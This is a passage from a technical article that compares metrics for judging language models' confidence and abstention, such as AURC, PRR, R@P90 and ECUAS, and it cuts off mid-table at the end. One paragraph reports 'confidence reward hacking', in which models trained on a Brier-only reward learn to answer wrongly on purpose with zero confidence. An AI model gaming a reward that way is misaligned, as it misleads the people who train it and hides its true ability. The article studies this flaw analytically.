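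Luo and colleagues use an equivalent formula that gives each error's contribution to AURC. A wrong answer at rank k belongs to every set from the top k to the full list, so it adds (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N)/N. The errors at ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10 add 0.110, 0.048, 0.021 and 0.010. An error at rank 1 would add 0.293. The errors at ranks 9 and 10 don't affect AP, because no correct answer ranks below them.

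The difference becomes large if 100 more wrong answers join the bottom of the list.

| Measure | Ten answers | With 100 wrong answers added at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| R@P90 | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.833 | 0.994 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.189 | 0.798 |

AUROC is now nearly perfect because the score ranks almost every wrong answer below every correct one, but AURC is very poor because it averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, and the system would be wrong at most of them more often than not.

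When the answers stay the same, AP and AURC seldom favor different rankings, because both put most weight on the top. Exchanging ranks 4 and 5 in the running example lowers AURC by 0.025, and exchanging ranks 7 and 8 lowers it by 0.014. In general, moving a correct answer up to rank k, past a wrong answer, lowers AURC by 1/(N × k), so an exchange higher in the ranking always improves AURC more. This is not always true of AP. In W W W W C C C C W C, for example, exchanging the last two answers raises AP slightly more than exchanging ranks 4 and 5 does, although exchanging ranks 4 and 5 lowers AURC more than twice as much.

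Published AURC values also depend on how they are calculated. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which would give 0.169 on the running example.

### Taking accuracy out

Random scores give an expected AURC equal to the model's error rate, regardless of the number of answers. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero unless every answer is correct, because full coverage includes the wrong answers. For six correct and four wrong answers, the lowest possible AURC is 0.113.

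Phillips and colleagues therefore report the excess over that best value, which is 0.076 in the running example. A further step divides the excess by the distance between the best value and chance:

normalized AURC = (AURC − best AURC) / (error rate − best AURC)

That gives 0.076/0.287, or 0.26, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is chance.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) reverses the same scale, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, define it as the area gained over random withholding, divided by the area that a perfect ranking would gain. For right-or-wrong answers over the full range of coverage, it equals 1 minus normalized AURC, or 0.74 here. Vashurin and colleagues prefer PRR to AUROC and the precision–recall area because it also works with graded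 quality. A translation or summary is rarely just right or wrong, so researchers who want to compute AUROC for these tasks must choose a cutoff for "correct", and their choices have been quite arbitrary.

Normalizing removes most, but not all, of the effect of accuracy. An example is the earlier score that ranks half of the correct answers above everything else and orders the rest at random.

| Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | PRR | Chance-corrected AP |
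|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Some studies compute PRR only up to a certain share of withheld answers, written PRR@30% or PRR@50%. The error rate after withholding some answers depends only on how many of them were errors, so PRR@30% depends only on which answers are in the least confident 30 percent and how they are ordered. In the running example, exchanging ranks 4 and 5 leaves it unchanged, while exchanging ranks 7 and 8 raises it. PRR@30% covers the opposite end of the ranking from AP, so it is a good choice for an assistant that answers most questions but a poor one for a tool that answers few.

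| Measure | Value for random scores | Depends on accuracy | Where ranking mistakes count most | Ignores calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | about the accuracy | yes | top | yes |
| R@P90 | usually near 0% or 100% | yes | around one threshold | yes |
| AUROC | 0.5 | no | all pairs equal | yes |
| AURC | error rate | yes | top | yes |
| PRR | 0 | slightly | top | yes |
| PRR@30% | 0 | slightly | least confident 30% | yes |
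| Brier score | varies with the scores | yes | no fixed place | no |

### When the measure changes the winner

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, show how the choice of metric can matter. In function calling, a model writes a command for other software, such as a request to transfer money, and a wrong command may be impossible to undo. They tested confidence scores on eight models of 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, using ten test sets: four with one kind of task each, four that combined these kinds, and two that added requests no available function could satisfy.

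Their simplest score that worked well was the probability of the whole command. They also tried a variant that counts only the tokens where the model makes a real choice, such as which function to call or what value to give a parameter. It skips tokens that the required format or an earlier token largely settles, such as an equals sign or the rest of a function's name. A third score was semantic entropy over ten samples. For this score, they counted two commands as the same if they had the same arguments in any order. The table gives averages over the eight models on the four kinds of task combined.

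| Score | AUROC | Normalized AURC (lower is better) | PRR@30% | PRR@50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the command | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Probability of meaningful tokens | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The variant beat the plain probability on PRR in all ten test sets, at both 30 and 50 percent. On AUROC, the median difference across models was in the variant's favour in four sets, in the plain probability's favour in four, and zero to three decimals in the other two. None of these differences was statistically significant. Ye and colleagues suggest that the variant mainly improves the ranking of the most doubtful commands, which PRR@30% measures directly and AUROC reflects less strongly.

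That may be so, but the contrast is weaker than it looks, because the PRR figures are means over models and the AUROC differences are medians. The variant has the higher mean AUROC on nine test sets and ties on the tenth, so much of the disagreement could come from averaging differently. The PRR gains are also small, between 0.01 and 0.06. Ye and colleagues didn't test them for significance, and they point out that the ten test sets overlap, so the results are not independent.

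Semantic entropy has a lower mean AUROC than the plain probability but a higher mean PRR@30% in all eight sets without impossible requests. Both figures are means over the same models, so the change in ranking comes from the measure. Normalized AURC also ranks semantic entropy lower, by a wide margin. This is probably because models are nearly certain of most tokens in a command, so the ten samples often agree and many commands tie for the highest confidence. Semantic entropy can then pick out the worst commands but can't order the best ones. That makes it a better choice than the plain probability for blocking the most doubtful 30 percent of commands, but not for running only the safest 10 percent.

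### Training a model to rank its answers

Luo and colleagues use AURC as a training signal. Their method, RLSR, builds on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They compare it with RLVR, which rewards only correct answers, and with RLCR, which rewards correct answers too but subtracts the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, so it also trains for calibration.

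RLSR pools 1,536 answers, 32 for each of 48 questions, and ranks them by stated confidence. It rewards a correct answer, or penalizes a wrong one, by the weight that an error at that rank would have in AURC. In a pool of ten, that weight would be 2.93 for the most confident answer and 0.10 for the least confident. AURC only penalizes errors, so Luo and colleagues added the reward to let the model learn from correct answers too.

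They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and separately on mathematics problems. These results are for the same kinds of questions as in training.

| Training | AURC, HotPotQA | ECE, HotPotQA | Precision at 10% coverage, HotPotQA | AURC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.28 | 0.25 |
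| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.24 | 0.18 |

RLCR has the best calibration and RLSR has the best AURC on both. RLSR also has the best AURC on unfamiliar kinds of question, at 0.41 against 0.46 for RLCR after training on HotPotQA.

AURC improves with better answers as well as better ranking, so these figures alone don't show which one improved. Two other results suggest that the ranking did. When no answers were withheld, RLSR made about as many errors as the other methods or slightly more. Luo and colleagues also compared confidence on only those questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong. RLSR's mean confidence was 0.89 on the first group and 0.52 on the second, compared with 0.45 and 0.39 for RLCR and 1.00 and 0.98 for RLVR. The gap between the groups depends on the scale of the scores, so an AUROC on the same questions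 would have been stronger evidence.

They then tested the models trained on HotPotQA on medical exam questions, at a single operating point with a precision target of 75 percent. They chose each threshold on 1,272 questions and checked it on 1,273 others. RLVR never reached the target. RLCR answered 1.4 percent of the test questions with 72.2 percent precision, and RLSR answered 3.0 percent with 78.9 percent precision. Luo and colleagues conclude that only RLSR met the target, but RLSR gave only about 38 answers, 30 of them correct, and a 95 percent interval for its true precision runs from about 63 to 90 percent. RLCR gave only about 18 answers, so the test can't reliably separate the two methods.

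The model answered just under 60 percent of these questions correctly, so RLSR's recall at the target was only about 4 percent. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a good AURC doesn't guarantee useful coverage at any particular error rate. An operator with a fixed target still needs a measure like R@P90.

### Putting a price on abstaining

None of these measures asks what an error or an abstention costs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a simple measure that does. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention counts as zero. Averaged over all questions, this comes to

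utility = coverage × (precision − τ)

A system is therefore worth using only if its precision is above τ. After rank 5 in the running example, coverage is 50 percent and precision is 80 percent, so utility is 0.025 at τ = 0.75 and −0.05 at τ = 0.9, where it would be better to answer nothing.

The drawback is that someone has to choose τ. Estienne and colleagues avoid this with ECUAS (expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems), a family of measures that averages over all possible costs of abstaining.

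1. A wrong answer costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and an abstention costs γ.
2. For each γ, the system makes what would be the best decision if its confidence were accurate. By Chow's rule, it answers when its stated chance of being wrong is at most γ.
3. The cost that results is averaged over all values of γ from 0 to 1, with weights that depend on a parameter n.

Calibration matters in the second step because the system has to act on its stated confidence and can't use a threshold tuned on graded answers. Suppose again that the running example's stated confidence is 95 percent for the first four answers, 85 percent for the next four and 75 percent for the last two. The table compares the total cost of acting on those confidences with the lowest cost any threshold could achieve.

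| Cost of abstaining | Answers given by stated confidence | Total cost | Best threshold gives | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | top 4 | 1.6 | none | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | top 8 | 2.4 | none | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | all 10 | 4.0 | top 8 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | all 10 | 4.0 | top 8 | 3.0 |

The model is overconfident, so the system answers too often at every cost shown. AP, AURC and R@P90 can't register this.

In the third step, u is the stated chance of being wrong, or 1 minus the confidence. When the number of possible answers is very large, as it is for free text, the average cost of one answer is as follows.

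| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | u | u + ln(1/u) |
| n = 1 | u² | u² + 2(1 − u) |

ECUAS₀ and ECUAS₁ are the averages of these costs over all answers. A system with zero confidence in every answer always abstains and scores 1 on both. The running example scores 0.90 and 0.68, so on ECUAS₀ it is only slightly better than always abstaining.

ECUAS₁, which weights all values of γ equally, is exactly the sum of two existing metrics, the Brier score and the error rate, or 0.2825 + 0.4 in the running example. This is because the formulas in the second row are the Brier score's penalty for each answer, plus 1 if the answer is wrong. For very large n, ECUAS approaches the error rate alone and hardly depends on the confidence.

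ECUAS₀ penalizes confident errors much more than ECUAS₁ does, because it weights each abstention cost γ by 1/γ. Abstention costs between 0.0001 and 0.001 therefore count as much as those between 0.1 and 1. Under ECUAS₀, a wrong answer costs 4.6 at 99 percent confidence and 9.2 at 99.99 percent. Under ECUAS₁, both cost about 2. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences, but the difference between 4.6 and 9.2 matters only when an error is more than a hundred times as bad as an abstention.

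*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar average that counts benefits instead of costs. At each required confidence level τ, a system earns 1 − τ for every correct answer it gives and τ for every wrong answer it withholds, and the total is divided by what a perfect system would earn. A perfect confidence score gets 1. For a model that is right half the time, a constant confidence of 0.5 gets 0.75, although ECE is zero in both cases. An uninformative confidence score can therefore get a high value, as it can with AP when the model is accurate, so 0.75 doesn't mean three quarters of the way to perfect.

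### ECUAS on trivia questions

Estienne and colleagues compared three confidence scores on 455 TriviaQA questions and graded the answers by hand. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

| Score | Error rate | AUROC | ECE | AURC | ECUAS₀ | ECUAS₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 11.9% | 0.891 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.272 | 0.182 |
| P(True) | 11.9% | 0.881 | 0.089 | 0.026 | 0.573 | 0.205 |
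| Stated percentage | 10.8% | 0.853 | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.462 | 0.188 |

The first and last rows have almost the same AURC, at 0.025 for the answer's probability and 0.024 for the stated percentage, but their ECUAS₀ values are 0.272 and 0.462. An operator would have no reason to prefer either measure based on AURC, but would strongly prefer the answer's probability based on ECUAS₀.

The two rows cover slightly different answers because asking for a percentage changed some of them. P(True) and the answer's probability score the same answers, so comparing them is cleaner. Their AUROC and AURC are also nearly equal, but their ECUAS₀ differs by a factor of two, probably because a few wrong answers had P(True) scores close to 1. On ECUAS₁, which penalises such errors less, the gap shrinks to 0.023.

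The choice of n can change which method scores better. For the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, P(True) does slightly better than the answer's probability on ECUAS₁ (0.117 against 0.121) but far worse on ECUAS₀ (0.449 against 0.213). An evaluator who averages over costs doesn't have to pick a single cost, but must still decide which costs matter most.

Some of the AURC values in the comparison are doubtful. Ministral 8B got 23.1 percent of its answers wrong, so even the worst possible ranking would have an AURC of only about 0.57, yet the AURC for its stated percentages is listed as 0.673. Straight lines between widely spaced thresholds could produce such a figure, since stated percentages take few distinct values. This is another reason to rely on the pair with P(True).

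### Is it a flaw to ignore calibration?

Estienne and colleagues call it "a major flaw" that AURC doesn't penalize over- or underestimated confidence, because users can't easily interpret a score that doesn't reflect the chance of being correct. The objection applies equally to AP, R@P90 and AUROC. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 146 papers that use uncertainty scores to predict correctness and found that 81 reported only ranking measures like these.

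On the other side, *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) reasons that systems usually abstain by applying a threshold to a score, so they perform only as well as that score ranks the questions. Ye and colleagues add that recalibration changes where the threshold should be but not which score is better, because rescaling that preserves the order of the scores doesn't affect a ranking measure. Vashurin and colleagues likewise treat calibration as a later step, using an order-preserving method fitted on separate graded answers.

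The two opposite scores described earlier, for a model with 60 percent accuracy, show how far apart the two positions can be.

| Measure | 0.6 for every answer | 0.99 if correct, 0.98 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| PRR | 0 | 1 |
| ECUAS₀ | 0.77 | 1.58 |
| ECUAS₁ | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The second score ranks the answers perfectly, but its ECUAS₀ is worse than that of never answering. Rescaling its two values to 1 and 0 would lower ECUAS₀ to 0.40, the lowest value possible at this accuracy. Recalibration can have a large effect in practice too. Estienne and colleagues found that recalibrating VGG19, an image classifier tested on photographs in 100 categories, lowered its ECUAS₀ from 0.97 to 0.50, on a scale where a system that ignores the picture scores 1. Its AURC got slightly worse, rising from 0.082 to 0.092.

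ECUAS measures a score without recalibrating it, while ranking measures come closer to showing how well the score could perform after recalibration. Estienne and colleagues accept this distinction, writing that their measures may not be appropriate if the user will set the threshold empirically and doesn't need interpretable scores. That exemption covers most of the systems discussed so far, in which an operator grades some answers and picks one threshold. It doesn't cover a product that shows "85 percent" to thousands of users who differ on how bad an error would be, or an operator who has no graded answers.

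The defence of ranking also relies on an order-preserving rescaling to fix the scores, which does not always work. In Ye and colleagues' results, accuracy under P(True) rose to about 75 percent at a confidence of 0.2, fell to 63 percent at 0.5, climbed to nearly 90 percent at 0.8 and then declined. Calibrating such a score means reordering the answers, which also changes AP and AURC.

Phillips and colleagues report target calibration error instead of ECE because they care about particular operating points, not calibration over the whole scale. For an operator with one precision target, the most sensible addition to R@P90 seems to be checking the chosen threshold on new questions, because the operator will use that threshold.

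Estienne and colleagues also object to using AUROC, ECE or the Brier score to compare systems that give different answers. They liken it to comparing two systems on two different datasets, because each system is scored on its own set of right and wrong answers. In their results, with the answer's probability as the score, Qwen3.5 9B has a higher AUROC than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.923 against 0.855), but it gets 25.1 percent of the questions wrong, compared with Gemini's 6.4 percent. Gemini has the lower, and therefore better, AURC (0.015 against 0.070) and ECUAS₀ (0.213 against 0.484).

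Qwen's AUROC is not a good reason to choose it over Gemini. Comparing AUROCs can still help a researcher see how well each model's score separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, but the result partly reflects the kind of mistakes each model makes. Gemini's few remaining errors may be harder to spot. Luo and colleagues removed that difference by restricting the comparison to questions that both models got right or both got wrong, but this leaves out the questions that only one model got right.

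## How mixed topics, tied scores, refusals and wrong labels distort the result

A confidence score can do well on both metrics if it separates easy topics from hard ones, even if it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within a topic. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half from a topic where it is 90 percent accurate and half from a topic where it is 30 percent accurate. Its confidence is 0.9 for every answer on the easy topic and 0.3 for every answer on the hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it gives no help in choosing which questions to answer within either topic.

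The model gets 450 of the easy questions and 150 of the hard ones right, so there are 600 correct answers and 400 wrong ones.

- **R@P90.** Giving all 500 easy answers yields a precision of exactly 90 percent and a recall of 450/600, or 75 percent. Adding hard answers lowers precision below the target.
- **AUROC.** Of the correct answers, 75 percent are on the easy topic, and of the wrong answers, 87.5 percent are on the hard one. The correct answer therefore has the higher score in 0.75 × 0.875 = 65.6 percent of pairs, and the two tie in 31.3 percent. Counting ties as half gives 0.81.
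- **AP.** With the answers in random order within each topic, precision stays near 0.9 through the easy answers and then falls to 0.6, averaging 0.716 over the correct answers on the hard topic. AP is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.716 = 0.85.

Another score, for comparison, ignores the topic, ranks half of the correct answers in each topic above all other answers, and orders the rest at random.

| Score | AUROC within each topic | AUROC overall | AP | R@P90 |
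|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 75% |
| Finds half of the correct answers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 55% |

The topic score has the best overall AUROC and R@P90 and nearly ties on AP. This result is fair for an operator whose users ask about both topics equally often, since answering only the easy topic is then a sensible policy. But if 80 percent of the questions are on the hard topic, the topic score's R@P90 falls to 43 percent and its AUROC to 0.70. If all the questions are on the hard topic, no threshold reaches 90 percent precision.

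Measuring each topic separately exposes the problem if the measure is AUROC, but R@P90 can still mislead. The topic score's R@P90 is 100 percent on the easy topic and zero on the hard one, a difference that reflects the model's accuracy on each topic rather than the quality of the score.

### Which topic an improvement helps

AP also affects which topic a developer has most reason to work on. It favours the easy topic even in the two-topic example, which is far from the extreme case in the third theorem of McDermott and colleagues, where one group has almost no positives. The table shows the effect of ranking the answers within one topic perfectly while keeping every easy answer above every hard one.

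| Ranking within topics | AP | AUROC | R@P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in both | 0.85 | 0.81 | 75% |
| Perfect in the easy topic | 0.93 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Perfect in the hard topic | 0.90 | 0.92 | 100% |

A developer who selects by AP would choose the improvement on the easy topic, which adds nothing to recall at 90 percent precision. The improvement on the hard topic lets the system give all 150 correct answers there and stay above 90 percent precision, because 600 correct answers out of 650 is 92 percent.

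McDermott and colleagues warn against taking the theorem to mean that AP is good at separating a high-risk group from a low-risk one, since the theorem concerns repairs within a single group. In another simulation, with 200 cases per group, they made the most valuable repair at each of 50 steps. Choosing repairs by the precision–recall area improved the ranking much more in the group with 5 percent positives than in the group with 1 percent, while choosing by AUROC improved both about equally.

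### Long answers

A long answer raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because it contains many statements that can each be right or wrong. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* introduces SALT, a benchmark in which each task has exactly one correct output, such as the product of two matrices, so a program can grade every element by exact match.

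The paper distinguishes two versions of AUROC. "Macro-AUROC" compares correct and wrong elements across all responses, while "micro-AUROC" compares them only within the same response. A model can have a high macro-AUROC because it is more confident throughout easy responses than throughout hard ones, even if its confidence doesn't separate correct from wrong elements within any response.

Errors in SALT cluster by response. When 15 percent of the preceding elements were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. Difficulty also varies between tasks. On average, models got 68 percent of elements right when predicting the output of computer code and 38 percent when translating DNA sequences. A score that only identifies responses with many errors can therefore do well on the pooled measure. Within single responses, many of the more than 50 models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7,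 often little better than chance.

The paper nevertheless uses a pooled AUROC, computed over whole lines, as its main ranking measure. This suits a system that discards unreliable lines wherever they occur. For a tool that highlights doubtful numbers in one matrix, the relevant measure is the within-response AUROC, which is undefined for responses that are entirely right or entirely wrong because they contain no right-wrong pairs to compare.

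### Tied scores

Models that state their confidence often give round percentages, so many answers share a score. A threshold accepts or rejects all answers with the same score together, which can greatly reduce recall.

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 500 were 98 percent likely to be correct, 300 were 70 percent likely and 200 were 20 percent likely. R@P90 was 85 percent, which required giving 200 of the 300 answers in the middle group. If those 300 answers share one score, the system has to give all of them or none. Giving all of them along with the top 500 means 700 correct answers out of 800, a precision of 87.5 percent, which is below the required 90 percent. The system can therefore give only the top 500, and recall falls to 490/740, or 66 percent.

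An evaluation program can hide this loss by ordering the tied answers. The next table compares four ways to treat the middle group of 210 correct and 90 wrong answers. The other two groups stay in random order.

| Treatment of the 300 tied answers | AP | R@P90 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep together | 0.94 | 66% |
| Random order | 0.95 | 85% |
| Correct answers first | 0.97 | 95% |
| Wrong answers first | 0.93 | 66% |

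AP varies by 0.04, while R@P90 varies by 29 points. A program that keeps answers in the order of the input file, as one of the tools Chen and colleagues examined does, could return any R@P90 from 66 to 95 percent. The risk of a misleading result is greatest if the file lists correct answers first.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) reports a test on 50 school mathematics problems, with agreement among four samples as the confidence score. The 30 most confident answers were all correct, but the cutoff fell inside a group of eight tied answers, so the perfect result depended on the order in which the file stored them. Ordering the tied answers at random gives an expected accuracy of 99.17 percent, with possible values from 96.7 to 100 percent.

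Evaluators can calculate such an expected value without any shuffling. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025), whose scores take only three values, gives the formula. Suppose b answers with E errors rank above the tie, the tied group has m answers with e errors, and the system takes j of them at random. Then

expected error rate = (E + j × e/m) / (b + j)

The mathematics example could have 28 correct answers above the tie and eight tied answers, one of them wrong, for the last two of 30 places. If those two places are filled at random from the tied answers, the expected error rate is (0 + 2 × 1/8)/30, or 0.83 percent.

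R@P90 has no equally simple formula, because the threshold depends on how tied answers are ordered, so evaluators have to shuffle the ties many times and average the results. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) did this for a different measure, the area under the accuracy–coverage curve. The model's stated confidence about images of bowel tissue took only four values. The average settled after 20 shuffles, but the interval around it took 100, and the final analysis used 200. The paper also scored the same confidences under two independent shuffles to measure how much of the ranking comes from the tie-break alone.

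The right way to treat ties depends on how the system will choose which questions to answer. If it applies a plain threshold, it can achieve only the figure computed with ties kept together. If the operator is willing to give a random two thirds of the tied answers, the system can also achieve the figure for random order. Breaking ties with a second signal, such as the probability of the answer, is usually better than either, because it may also improve the ranking. Placing correct answers first is never legitimate, because correctness is unknown when the system must answer or abstain.

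Handling ties badly can also make a score look worse than it is. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, correcting AUROC for ties raised it from 0.870 to 0.919 for agreement among four samples and from 0.926 to 0.945 for eight. The correction was larger with four samples, probably because they allow fewer distinct scores.

### Models that decline in words

When a model replies "I don't know", the evaluator has no answer to grade. Some evaluators drop these questions and compute the ranking measures on the rest, which changes the test set in the model's favour.

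Suppose the model in the 1,000-answer example declines all 300 questions in the middle group, and the evaluator drops them. Of the remaining 700 answers, 530 are correct.

| | All 1,000 answered | 300 declined and dropped |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| AP | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| R@P90 | 85% | 95% |
| Correct answers given at 90% precision | 630 | 501 |

With refusals, every measure improves, but users get 129 fewer correct answers at the same precision. Recall rises because its denominator no longer includes the 210 correct answers the model could have given. Reporting correct answers as a share of all 1,000 questions avoids this problem, since that share falls from 63 percent without refusals to 50 percent with them.

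Wrong answers given with very low confidence have much the same effect, and some training methods encourage them. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking". Suppose the only reward is the negative of the Brier penalty, and a model has a 70 percent chance of answering correctly. If it tries to answer correctly and reports 70 percent confidence, its average reward is −0.21. If it deliberately answers wrongly with zero confidence, it gets 0, the maximum. Adding 1 for each correct answer raises the average reward for the honest attempt to 0.49, which removes theincentive to answer wrongly. Tan and colleagues found that models do learn this behavior on practical datasets under rewards that permit it.

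*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* excluded invalid answers and refusals, so it computed AUROC on only 1,784 of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and 349 of 500 from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. On TriviaQA, a trained selector, which judges whether a proposed answer is correct, had an AUROC of 0.852, against 0.779 for the original model's P(True). This comparison is fair because both methods judged the same answers. AUROC is harder to compare between TriviaQA and NQ-Open, because the exclusions removed 11 percent of the TriviaQA questions and 30 percent of the NQ-Open questions.

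The paper's main comparison keeps every question and uses the utility measure described earlier, with τ set to 0.65 and 0.85. A larger τ means a heavier penalty for errors. The researchers compared systems that filter the answers of the original Qwen3-14B with versions of the model trained by reinforcement learning to decline in words. The last two columns are shares of all TriviaQA questions, calculated from the published coverage and error rates.

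| System | Coverage | Average utility | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | −0.141 | 45% | 34% |
| Trained to decline, penalty varies with τ | 27.6% | +0.009 | 22% | 6.1% |
| Trained to decline, fixed penalty | 46.3% | −0.027 | 32% | 14% |
| Threshold on calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | +0.024 | 16% | 4.6% |
| Threshold on the trained selector | 30.9% | +0.042 | 26% | 4.5% |

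The selector gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the model trained with a varying penalty, so it is better however heavily wrong answers are penalized. The model trained with a fixed penalty gives more correct answers than the selector but also more wrong ones, so which of the two is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. On these figures, the fixed-penalty model would be better only if τ were below about 0.36. On NQ-Open, every system had negative utility, so abstaining on every question would have been better.

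Changing the stated threshold also had little effect on the models that decline in words. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage on TriviaQA by about two percentage points in the two versions for which the paper reports the change.

Zhang and colleagues use another method, which doesn't require setting penalties. They count how many questions the trained model answers, take the same number of the most confident answers from a system with a threshold, and compare the error rates. If the cutoff falls inside a tie, they choose among the tied answers at random. The next table gives averages over three models and three sets of factual questions. The last column is for a model trained only to answer accurately, whose confidence score comes from a probe of its internal activations.

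| Method that trains the model to abstain | Its own error rate | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

Each row has its own coverage, so comparisons work across a row but not down a column. TruthRL clearly beats the threshold on the original model, but a lower error rate at equal coverage can come from better answers or from better choices about what to withhold. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues extend the earlier formula for unchanged answers:

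error rate = (original error rate − net share of answers corrected − (1 − coverage) × abstention precision) / coverage

For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, TruthRL answered 72.7 percent of the questions with an error rate of 16.2 percent, compared with 22.1 percent for semantic entropy on the original model. Corrected answers account for 6.1 points of the difference. Abstention slightly reduced TruthRL's advantage, with a precision of 86.2 percent against 86.8 percent for semantic entropy. Averaged over all nine combinations, the two precisions are also almost equal, at 84.3 and 84.6 percent. TruthRL's advantage therefore came from getting more answers right, not from better selection of which answers to withhold.

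The comparison covers only questions on which every method produced a valid output. Zhang and colleagues excluded failures such as endless repetition because these occurred mostly in the untrained models, and counting them as errors would have made their own method look better. This was a cautious choice, but it means the error rates apply to an easier situation than a real user faces.

Neither protocol gives AP or R@P90 for a model that declines in words. An evaluator can attach a confidence score to each answer the model does give, but this produces only part of a curve. Zhang and colleagues tried this with TruthRL on Qwen3-8B. The combination was competitive at low coverage, and sometimes better than their own method, but the curve stops at the share of questions the model answers. If precision is still above 90 percent at that point, the evaluator can't tell how many more questions the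 model could have answered before precision fell to 90 percent.

### Wrong labels

All of these measures depend on labels that mark each answer as correct or wrong, and a program usually assigns them. Estienne and colleagues found such labels unreliable and checked them for 455 TriviaQA questions, after removing questions with ambiguous wording or outdated answers. On 256 of the questions, every system's answer matched a reference answer exactly. The researchers reviewed the answers to the other 199 by hand.

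The automatic procedure they compared with their own labels looked for an exact match and, failing that, asked Gemini 3 Flash whether the answer meant the same as a reference answer. Even this fairly careful procedure marked many correct answers as wrong. Ministral 8B's measured error rate fell from 36.9 percent with automatic labels to 23.7 percent with human ones, a net change of about 60 answers.

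The corrections also changed which confidence score came out best.

| Model | Score | AUROC, automatic labels | AUROC, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | Probability of the answer | 0.864 | 0.880 |
| Ministral 8B | P(True) | 0.807 | 0.895 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probability of the answer | 0.687 | 0.729 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stated percentage | 0.686 | 0.780 |

With automatic labels, the probability of the answer has the highest AUROC for both models. With human labels, P(True) is best for Ministral and the stated percentage is best for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The order also reverses for both models on ECUAS₀, the cost measure that penalizes confident errors most. The result for Gemini is less certain because, by the human labels, it got only about 20 of the 455 questions wrong, and an AUROC based on so few errors is imprecise.

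Label errors do the most damage when they are related to the confidence score, because errors that share a cause with it systematically favour one score over another. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that errors unrelated to the score add noise and can pull AUROC towards 0.5, but do not create this bias.

Their main example is answer length. Many studies grade an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of its six words matches. ROUGE-L (F1), a common overlap measure, scores this 0.29, below the usual pass mark of 0.5, so the answer is labeled "wrong". The probability of the whole text also tends to fall as the answer gets longer, because each additional word multiplies it by a number below 1.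 The long answer therefore gets low confidence and a "wrong" label, and the evaluation counts this as a success for the confidence score.

Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of labelling answers across four models, four datasets and eight uncertainty scores. Answer length was a competitive confidence score when the labels came from measures of word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. They also had four annotators label each of 450 answers, and found that language-model judges agreed best with the human labels.

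They therefore recommend such judges, but advise checking them against human labels first. They also warn that a model used both as judge and as part of the confidence score could repeat its mistakes in both roles. The results for Ministral show that a judge can be wrong often enough to change a ranking, even when it is the best automatic option.

### Why errors at the top matter most for R@P90

A correct answer labelled "wrong" near the top of the ranking counts as one of the errors that a 90 percent precision target allows, so fewer answers further down can be included. The 1,000-answer example shows this effect if 20 of its correct answers are labelled "wrong".

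| Where the 20 mislabelled answers are | AUROC | AP | R@P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mislabelled | 0.89 | 0.95 | 85% |
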